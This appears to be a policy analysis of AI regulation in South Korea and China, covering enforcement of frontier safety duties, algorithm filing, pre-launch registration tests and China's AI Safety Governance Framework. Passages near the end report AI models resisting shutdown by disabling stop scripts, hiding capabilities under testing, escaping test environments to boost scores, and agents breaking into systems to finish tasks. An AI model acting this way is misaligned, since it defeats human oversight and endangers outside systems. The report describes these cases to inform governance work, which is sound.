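MSIT can investigate when it learns of a possible breach of Article 32 or receives a complaint, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. It can request data, carry out inspections and order a company to stop or correct the breach. The European Commission can also test the model itself, a power that neither DLA Piper nor Eichen lists for MSIT.

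A company that breaches Article 32, for example by failing to assess a frontier model's risks, can be fined only if it then fails to comply with an order. Article 43 allows a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can directly fine a company that doesn't tell users in advance that its product runs on generative AI, or one that lacks a required domestic representative. Cooley also lists refusing an inspection as an offence, but DLA Piper, which gives the article numbers, does not.

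The maximum fine of 30 million won is tiny for any company able to train such a model. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, it is 0.003% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be 30 billion won. An order to suspend a service would hurt far more than the fine, since the company could lose its South Korean customers. But the penalty under the Act for defying that order would also be at most 30 million won, so the ministry would have to rely on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

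Even the small fine is on hold for now. While preparing the decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period for fines of at least a year, which can end no earlier than 22 January 2027. By January 2026, Jie reports, the ministry also planned not to investigate during that time, and officials said they might extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions. The ministry can still legally issue corrective orders, as Eichen points out, but it can hardly establish a breach without investigating.

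The grace period makes much less sense for Article 32 than for small firms learning the labelling rules. The few companies that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP have large legal departments, and those that sell in Europe have to do similar work for the EU. The ministry could have enforced Article 32 from the first day and kept the grace period for everyone else.

### Was it the first in the world?

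Officials wrongly described the duty as the world's first legal safety obligation for frontier AI, although deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man told reporters that the government was not boasting. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, four months before the National Assembly voted. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than five months before South Korea's. South Korea's safety institute gives the 2 August date in its notice of a Korean-language guide to the EU's code of practice, *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026).

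The duties are also similar. Providers of models that pose systemic risk in the EU must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their facilities from cyberattack. The EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of South Korea's, so its rules cover more models. Jie's report contrasts South Korea's technical threshold with an EU approach based on uses such as health care and hiring. That is accurate for the EU's rules on high-risk systems but leaves out its separate rules on general-purpose models. The same omission may explain the official claim.

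It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that, between January and August 2026, South Korea had enforcement powers in force for its frontier duty while the EU did not. The European Commission could not investigate or fine the providers of these models until 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026). But the South Korean government had already promised to leave most of its own powers unused. ITIF credits the Act with being the first to combine national strategy, industrial promotion and regulation in one law, which fits the Act much better.

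### Bills on dangerous models and AI agents

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). On 7 August, seven were with the science committee and two were still in the public notice period. Most deal with labels, training data, workers, children or public bodies' use of AI, but two directly concern frontier risks.

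Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and colleagues introduced the first bill on 3 August. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, and would set up a system for responding to cyber threats. The sponsors argue that the current Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate safety regime for high-risk models. They apparently give Article 32 little weight. Their bill could close that article's largest gap, because the state could designate a model for the danger it poses, whatever its size. The bill's effect would depend largely on what evidence the state needs to designate a model and what the developer must then do.

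The other bill, which Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and colleagues proposed on 25 June, concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating software and other tools. Companies would have to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of security failures and malfunctions when it connects to outside systems. The bill comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the draft safety notice's definitions, and it would apply before an agent starts work. About three months after the bill was proposed, as 김 reports, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website.

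MSIT is considering changes of its own. In March 2026 it set up a study group on improving the Act, and BSA, which takes part, expects the group to examine three questions about Article 32:

- whether total training compute is still the right measure;
- whether the duty should attach to a model or to each of the systems built on it, of which there may be hundreds;
- which company in the chain should carry the duty.

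BSA has asked the ministry to suspend the safety notice until the group finishes, so that companies do not build procedures they soon have to replace. Replacing them would be a real burden, but only for a handful of very large developers. Waiting could leave Article 32 without binding methods when the grace period ends, and the ministry can revise a notice later without an Assembly vote.

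## China's algorithm filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, wrote the country's first two binding rules on AI with news feeds and face-swapping apps in mind. Both require companies to give the CAC details of certain algorithms that reach the public, a process called algorithm filing. This duty depends on how much influence a service could have over its audience, whereas South Korea's safety duty depends on how much computation went into a model.

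### The two rules

The provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. According to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation from Stanford, they cover algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results or dispatch work. Companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and arrange for staff to intervene in prominent places such as front pages and lists of trending searches. Users can switch off personalised recommendations. Companies may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and platforms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest.

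The provisions on deep synthesis took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis means using techniques such as deep learning to generate or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. According to AGORA's translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), providers must verify users' identities, review what users enter and what the system produces, and label output that might mislead the public. Companies must also carry out a security assessment if they offer tools that edit faces or voices, or tools that could generate material touching on national security or "the nation's image".

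Both are departmental rules, which the CAC issued jointly with other ministries.

### Who has to file

The filing duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning they can shape what many people think or move them to act together. Neither rule defines these phrases. The closest thing to a definition is the recommendation rule's list of factors for grading providers, which includes content type, number of users, the importance of the data and how much the algorithm interferes with users' behavior. None of these factors measures an algorithm's technical capability, so a social network has to file even the short formula behind its trending list, while a developer doesn't have to file a powerful model that it keeps in its laboratory.

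In practice, the filing requirement has applied widely. The first filings ranged from search filters to apps that recommend parenting tips, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app, because each algorithm needs its own.

The deep synthesis rule also covers "technical supporters", such as a developer that supplies a model for another company's app. For example, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise notes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024) that Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as the provider of a consumer app and website and again as the technical supporter of products for businesses. The law firm Han Kun, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), interprets the audience trigger as applying to supporters too. On that reading, a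 developer whose only customer used the model for internal chemical research would probably not have to file.

### A filing step by step

1. The company launches its service. Within ten working days it must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public.
2. The local CAC office receives the filing and forwards it to the central CAC for a final decision, as WIRED's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* (2026) describes. If the documents are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish an entry. If not, they must explain the refusal within the same period.
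3. The company displays the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the public entry.
4. It updates the filing within ten working days of any change to the filed information, and cancels it within 20 working days of closing the service.

A service can therefore run for 40 working days, or eight weeks, before anyone accepts its filing. The recommendation rule requires only that a filing be complete to be accepted, and has no provision for refusing an algorithm because it is dangerous. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that this original procedure was relatively easy and largely a formality, unlike the separate registration required for public generative services.

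Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* nonetheless describes registration as happening before deployment. App stores may be part of the reason, because the deep synthesis rule requires them to check an app's filing and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. A developer that wants to be in a store therefore has reason to file early.

The self-assessment report could be the most important part of the filing for safety, but the least is known about it. The recommendation rule requires the report without specifying its contents. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) shows, from screenshots in the CAC's user manual, that a company uploads the report as a PDF and fills in other pages with titles such as "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism". The company must also name every dataset used in training, give its source, and state whether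 the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. A more recent guide for foreign companies, *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), adds the staff responsible, security controls, monitoring and emergency procedures. The report could cover the misuse of a model or attacks on it, as Sheehan and Du note, but it could equally describe how the company removes forbidden content.

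The CAC does not publish most of this information, partly to protect trade secrets. The public entry is usually a single page with six short answers. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, the entries have been in a new CAC system since 9 November 2026, which handles generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services together and lets the public search by company, filing name or number.

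Filing does not appear to give officials direct access to an algorithm or its code. However, the recommendation rule lets them carry out their own security assessments and demand technical help and data, and the deep synthesis rule lets them require a provider to suspend services that pose larger information security risks. If a company fails to file, the authorities first issue a warning and order it to correct the breach. If it refuses, or the case is grave, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is somewhat less than South Korea's 30 million won, so the suspension is the more serious penalty.

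### Two published filings

Weibo, a Chinese social network, filed the algorithm behind its "hot search" list in the first batch of thirty, which the CAC released in August 2022. As Sheehan and Du report it, the entry amounts to this:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

For example, a topic with popularity figures of 100, 60 and 40 and a coefficient of 1.2 would score 200 × 1.2 = 240. A second topic with figures of 120, 80 and 50 and a coefficient of 0.9 would score 250 × 0.9 = 225, so it would rank lower despite being searched for and discussed more. These numbers are invented because the description does not give the real coefficient or explain how Weibo measures popularity. Sheehan and Du write that an outsider with no knowledge of the algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

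The formula also omits staff intervention, which the recommendation rule requires for lists like this one. An editor can remove a topic regardless of its score, and readers would probably most like to know about such removals.

The filing by Meituan, a food delivery company, is more useful. Meituan states that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and gives the rider the longest. Riders and journalists can compare that promise with what happens in practice, although the filing itself can't show whether the company keeps it.

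### How many filings there are

The CAC keeps three separate lists, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*: one for recommendation and similar algorithms, one for deep synthesis algorithms and one for generative services. Any total therefore needs to be read with care. The latest available count of algorithm filings, from Gradient Flow, excludes ordinary recommendation algorithms. Gradient Flow found 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, with 250 to 300 more each month. If that pace held, the total would have been between 8,200 and 9,100 by October 2026.

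The Cyberspace Administration of China's much lower figure of 1,245 for 31 October 2026 is the number of generative services that had completed the separate registration.

Officials receive 250 to 300 new filings a month for generative tools alone, or about a dozen every working day. Provincial offices share the work, but officials probably study few of the filings closely.

### Which problems came first

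Most of the problems that the recommendation rule addresses had appeared before it was issued. The earliest involved Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app, and its algorithm chose stories based on each reader's interests. That December its founder said in an interview that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not promote any particular values. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal within the month and ran three more attacks on recommendation algorithms in September 2017. In April 2018, almost four years before the recommendation rule, the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

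Advisers who helped draft the rule told Sheehan that a September 2020 magazine article and the public anger it caused were the reason for the provision on workers. The article was about riders for Meituan and its rival Ele.me, which together held 98% of the food delivery market. It described riders who ran red lights to meet the deadlines their apps set, and one who was killed by a bus at a junction. E-commerce platforms were also already using algorithms to charge customers different prices before the rule banned the practice.

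The idea of an algorithm registry seems to go back to 2016, when a student died after bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. The legal scholar Liu Deliang responded by calling for a register of algorithms. Sheehan found no earlier public proposal, though one expert the CAC consulted also pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

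The deep synthesis rule, which covers deepfakes, was partly a response to incidents and partly anticipatory. In February 2019 a user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a television drama, and in August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. These incidents mainly raised questions of privacy and the right to one's own image. The larger dangers people were discussing, such as fraud and election interference, had mostly not yet materialized in China.

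The rule also covered chatbots, more or less by accident. In May 2020 the research institute of the technology company Tencent published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unfair name for a useful technology and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted the term and gave it a much broader scope, which included software that answers questions in text. It signed the rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the rule was written mainly for faked faces and voices, and little in it was useful for regulating chatbots. The CAC soon started on another.

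The two rules therefore have a mixed record on the test of priority. They more clearly fail the test of target, since neither mentions mass-casualty misuse or loss of control. The term "national security" could cover almost anything, and it appears among duties about news, rumours and values.

### Regulatory skill or information control

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, argues that filing is valuable even if one disagrees with its original purpose. Regulators can reuse a registry for later rules, and officials learn about the technology and the companies behind it by running one. Other governments could borrow the structure and ask for different information.

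CYRILLA's translation of the deep synthesis rule shows that it refers companies to the filing procedure in the recommendation rule instead of creating its own. The 2023 measures on generative AI do the same. The CAC had itself built on earlier practice, having started a register of blockchain services in 2019.

There is less evidence that officials have learned much. When ByteDance's staff met the CAC to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan regards such meetings as awkward but necessary, because a regulator has to find out what it doesn't know before it can ask better questions or hire the right people. That is plausible, but it only describes how officials might learn. Better evidence would be a case in which officials read a filing, spotted a danger the company had missed and made it change the algorithm, but the CAC publishes nothing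 that would reveal such a case.

The competing view is that filing mainly helps the party control information. The campaign against Toutiao, the trigger for filing and the duty to promote approved values all support this view. Some algorithms on the register are designed to find and remove illegal content. Sheehan agrees that information control is the overriding goal of China's AI rules, and claims only that the tools can come to serve other goals. The provisions on workers and prices show that the rules already have other purposes, and Meituan's filing suggests that the pressure had some effect. But these provisions protect people from companies and give them no comparable protection from the state.

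Sheehan and Du compare filing with China's early attempts to control the internet, which looked clumsy and were dismissed by many observers as futile. The government learned how the industry worked and tightened its control until it had what it wanted. The comparison supports both views, because the skill officials gained was in controlling information.

The CAC's administrative capacity would probably carry over to frontier AI, since it already has a filing system, contacts in thousands of companies and a habit of requiring disclosure. Its expertise is less likely to, because reading about datasets and ranking formulas does not teach an official how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Sheehan himself doubted in 2023 that the CAC would keep its lead once regulation moved from online content to areas such as frontier research.

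## China's generative AI measures and the approval of services before launch

The CAC's rule for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, has been in force since 15 August 2023. It led to generative AI registration, in which officials test a public service before launch and can hold it back until its answers satisfy them. Neither South Korea nor Britain requires developers to pass such a test.

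### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three months later it issued the final text jointly with six other bodies, including the economic planning commission and the ministries for science and industry. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes a sharp shift from a draft dominated by control to a final text that gave more weight to innovation.

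The table compares the draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China |
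| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Effective measures to increase these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
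| Users' identity | Provider must require real identities | No such clause |
| Security assessment | Every service, before it reaches the public | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, with no stated deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | None of its own |

The change on accuracy probably mattered most to developers. No language model can guarantee true answers, so a regulator who applied the draft literally could have banned every chatbot. Other changes made less difference. The deep synthesis rule still requires providers to verify users' identities, and a duty to act promptly and report to the authorities is not much more lenient than the draft's three-month deadline. Although the final text sets no fines of its own, officials can suspend a service or impose penalties under the cybersecurity and data laws.

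The narrower scope matters most for frontier AI. The Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Han Kun pointed out in July 2023 that this greatly reduced the burden on developers during research and reassured firms that wanted to use AI internally. The exemption also means that a Chinese company has no duty under the Measures for a dangerous model it sells only to foreign customers.

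Some of the new material is industrial policy. Articles 5 and 6 encourage home-grown algorithms, chips and software platforms, and promote shared computing power and public training data. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other authorities take technical measures against services from abroad. China had already begun blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, as Pan and Xu note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026).

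### Duties on content and training data

Article 4 contains the main content duties. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out "fake and harmful information" and content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. The rest of the article covers discrimination, intellectual property, unfair competition, other people's health, reputation and privacy, and the transparency of the service. The item on terrorism concerns advocacy, and the article does not mention AI systems that help people build weapons or that escape control.

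Article 9 makes a provider responsible, as the producer, for whatever its service generates. A chatbot's operator is liable for the text as if its own staff had written it, whereas a social network can delete a post after a user publishes it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that this gives companies a reason to block too much rather than too little.

Article 7 extends the duties to model training. Providers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information. If people label the data by hand, Article 8 requires clear rules, training for the labellers and spot checks. During an inspection, the provider must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

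### How Article 17 became a gate

Article 17 requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society to carry out a security assessment and to file their algorithms under the recommendation rule, which allows filing up to ten working days after launch. It does not mention approval, and the final text dropped the draft's requirement that the assessment take place before launch.

In practice, officials restored approval before launch through the separate registration procedure. Bit Wise reports that scholars disagreed about what to call this procedure. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Sheehan thought the procedure was closer to licensing, because regulators withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

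The Guangzhou city government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, supports Sheehan's view. A company gets a form from the provincial CAC office, assesses its own model, and submits its documents together with test accounts. The documents include a security assessment report, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews them and runs its own safety test. If the model doesn't pass, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once it passes, the central CAC reviews the documents again, carries out a technical review and issues a number. A company that fails at this stage has to start over.

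Officials receive accounts both with and without the company's extra moderation, so they can see what the model produces when the filters are off. This access is useful to any regulator because someone who steals the model or gets around its filters can use any dangerous ability that the filters hide from ordinary users.

The procedure was less settled in 2024 than the guide suggests. Some of Bit Wise's sources believed that provincial offices only forwarded documents, and some lawyers had heard that the CAC used outside agencies for the tests. One lawyer said that practice came first and formal law might follow. The CAC publishes only successful registrations. Strictly speaking, a company cannot fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again.

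An app that simply calls a registered model through an API can register with the local CAC office without submitting a security assessment report. It then receives a launch number to display. This avoids duplicated work, but an app can also give a registered model new tools, such as control of a computer, that no security assessment report has to cover.

### More than a thousand registered services

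By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been registered and another 955 apps or functions had taken the lighter route, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Earlier figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

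| Date | Registered services | Apps on the lighter route |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC registered 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. The latest batch, for September and October, contained 133 services, or about three per working day. It included three services that run on phones and one human-like companion. Providers also file changes to registered services. According to a November headline from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops.

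At that pace, officials can't give many services the weeks of expert attention needed to test a frontier model seriously. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a thorough procedure only for high-risk models. That would also make sense for safety if officials judged risk by capability.

Local governments treat registration as a sign of industrial success, and those competing for a high count have little reason to want a difficult test. In January 2026, the Beijing municipal government advertised more than 200 registered models, 30% of the national total, in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

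### The test standard and its 31 risks

Companies use a technical standard to prepare for registration. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the original version, TC260-003, in February 2024, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction links it to registration and testing, so ignoring it carries considerable risk.

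Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft the successor. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), which translates the successor, expresses doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups. A company must write at least 2,000 questions to test what its model generates, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other risks.

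| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, obscenity | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Health, reputation, privacy | 140 |
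| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The standard allocates 1,130 questions to set subjects, and 850 of them (75%) cover values and discrimination. The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

For the main test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions and has people check the answers. It then draws at least 1,000 for software to check. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The 90% minimum applies to the model's output before any filter, so users of the finished service should see fewer bad answers.

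A separate test measures refusals. One bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. Another contains at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. The company samples at least 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. A company therefore can't pass by training its model to refuse every question about China.

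Training data must also pass checks. If more than 5% of a sample from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use that source. The company must then check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% of them must be clean. It must also check at least a tenth of all the data with software, and 98% of that sample must be clean. The 2025 version adds regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), which have more to do with security than with speech.

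### What a 90% pass mark allows

Suppose a company puts all 2,000 questions to its model. The number of bad answers it can give and still pass is

0.10 × 2,000 = 200.

With the minimum sample of 1,000, the limit is 100 bad answers. Every bad answer counts the same, whether it is an offensive joke or working instructions for a nerve agent. A model could fail all 50 questions on each of four risks and still pass if it answered everything else properly.

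This is a reasonable way to test for most of the listed harms, because one rude or biased answer does little damage and reducing the share of such answers improves the service. But an average is the wrong measure for failures so severe that a single one could be a disaster.

A sample of this size would also probably miss a rare failure. Imagine that one request in 10,000 produces a catastrophic answer. The chance that 2,000 independent questions reveal no such answer is

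(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82,

or 82%. If the service handled a million similar requests a day, it would give about 100 catastrophic answers daily. Even a perfect score would not rule this out. With no failures in 2,000 questions, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/2,000, or one in 667. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 questions without a failure.

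Real attackers make the problem worse because they rephrase a request until it works, rather than asking questions at random. A test for catastrophic misuse would need specialists who try to make the model fail, and a rule that one confirmed success stops the launch. A company can include weapons questions in its own bank, perhaps under terrorism or danger to health, but neither version requires it. The 2024 version mentions biological and chemical weapons in its general provisions but doesn't attach a test to them.

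### Measured effects on models

Chinese models refuse political questions more often than foreign ones. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five foreign models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

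It is harder to say how much of this comes from the Measures. Models trained on a censored internet would have gaps even without a regulator. Pan and Xu found that the language of the question made less difference than the model's country of origin, and that the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on less sensitive topics. Both results suggest deliberate restriction. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with the Measures having increased refusals, but it is a single model, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

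In a more precise comparison, Liu and colleagues gave ten models identical political requests and changed only the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. Their responses also depended more on whether a request would help people act together than on whether it criticised the government, and they were reluctant to help organise even peaceful pro-government rallies. This pattern matches the registration trigger, which depends on a service's capacity to mobilise society. General caution would not explain it, since a generally cautious model would treat the same rally alike in China and elsewhere.

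The study also found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to trick into answering. The high refusal rate that the standard rewards is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

The evidence that approval delays launches is weaker. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the news outlet 36kr that only about 45% of China's 305 models had registered by May 2024. But research institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have planned to launch them publicly. Repeated rounds of adjustment may hold up some companies, and Bit Wise suggested that others might launch abroad first or concentrate on business customers. Without published refusals or waiting times, nobody outside the CAC can calculate how much the process delays or prevents launches.

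### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

A leading app store began enforcing the rules two weeks before the Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, it removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to Han Kun. The store told developers that they lacked the licences they needed to operate in China.

The CAC's own campaigns have mostly concerned content. Between April and July 2025, it ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. According to the CAC's public account, quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic material.

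A similar campaign in 2026 was much larger. Merits & Tree, a Chinese law firm, reported in its monthly *人工智能月刊* (2026) that by July the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information in the first phase alone. The number of products is more than six times the number that had registered by either route three months later. Evidently, many AI products reach the public without registering, or break the rules after they register.

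Criminal law can also apply. According to Merits & Tree, in January 2026 a court heard the appeal in the first case in China where an AI service provider received a criminal sentence over pornographic content. None of these cases involved a model's ability to cause mass harm.

### Labels and companions

Since 1 September 2025, separate rules have required providers to put visible or audible notices on synthetic content that might mislead people, and to place a hidden marker in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the marker and warn users. In February 2026 the authorities cracked down on false information spread without an AI label, as Merits & Tree noted.

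Rules on human-like companion services, which imitate a person's character and engage the user emotionally, took effect in July 2026. Under the CAC's draft of December 2025, services would remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human would take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. Of all China's rules on generative services, these come closest to ordinary product safety, because the harm arises from the user's relationship with the system and can be fatal. But the harm affects users one at a time and calls for different safeguards from those needed for a model that could help cause an epidemic.

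### A real gate for the wrong danger

Registration arguably counts as safety regulation because it lets officials see a model before the public does, examine it without its filters, and keep it off the market indefinitely. Bit Wise suggests that such a system could become a powerful tool for governing future risks from frontier AI.

The argument that the approval process is content control rests on what officials look for. Every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected content security to be "front and center" in the tests. Legal scholars Zou and Zhang also identify the safety and security of information content as a particular aim of the Measures. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* adds that providers face lighter duties before launch for risks unrelated to information control.

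The second case is stronger, because the test of what a rule targets depends on the harms it lists. Neither the Measures nor the 31 risks include mass-casualty misuse or loss of control, and the questions and enforcement cases follow the same priorities. Some of the listed harms, such as bad medical advice, are real safety problems, but they are not severe enough to justify stopping a frontier model.

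China could change what services are tested for before launch without passing a new law. The standards committee could add a bank of questions on weapons and cyberattacks, have specialists rather than the companies write it, and set a pass mark that allows no confirmed failures. Extending the approval requirement to models that a company uses only internally would be harder, because the Measures themselves exempt them.

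## China's rules and standards on severe AI risks

Since 2024, Chinese officials have written a good deal about dangers that the registration tests leave out, including AI systems that escape human control, help people build weapons or autonomously attack computer networks. Most of their documents on these dangers are voluntary, and the binding ones require little of developers.

| Instrument | Legal force | Severe risks covered | New duty on developers |
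|---|---|---|---|
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Statute | None by name | None |
| Science and technology ethics review measures (December 2023) | Departmental rule | Highly autonomous decision systems in dangerous settings | Ethics review, with a second review by experts |
| Registration before export (October 2026) | Binding announcement by two ministries | AI-written malicious code; the strongest models and agents | Register before transferring the technology abroad |
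| National emergency plan (2025) | Government plan | AI safety in general | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | Voluntary guidance | Loss of control, cyberattack, weapons | None |
| Companies' safety commitments (December 2024) | Promise | Left largely to each company | None |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) | Researchers' proposal | Loss of control, cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse | None |

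### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the committee behind the test standard for registration, has published a version of this framework every September since 2024. The first appeared on 9 September 2024, and its purpose, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), was to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. In that version, TC260 warned that nobody could rule out a future loss of control, in which AI systems would gather resources for themselves, copy themselves and compete with humans for power. It also warned that AI could reduce the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

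Version 2.0 of the framework, released in September 2025, added five levels of risk and a principle on preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also note growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. They stress that the framework is not binding, though it may preview later standards or regulation.

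The third version, which TC260 wrote under the CAC's guidance, came out on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete. It describes models that refused to shut down and disabled the script meant to stop them, others that recognised they were being tested and hid what they could do, and some that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed human foresight and control.

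The framework distinguishes cyberattacks by criminals who use AI from attacks that AI agents carry out on their own. An agent given a legitimate task may break into a system if that seems the quickest way to finish. According to the framework, this could at worst cause a large-scale incident without warning. A content filter would offer little protection, since nobody asked the agent for anything forbidden.

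The framework grades risks by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Including intelligence improves on the registration requirement, which depends on a system's audience and not on what the model can do. But the other two factors depend on deployment, so a very capable model inside a laboratory could still receive a low grade.

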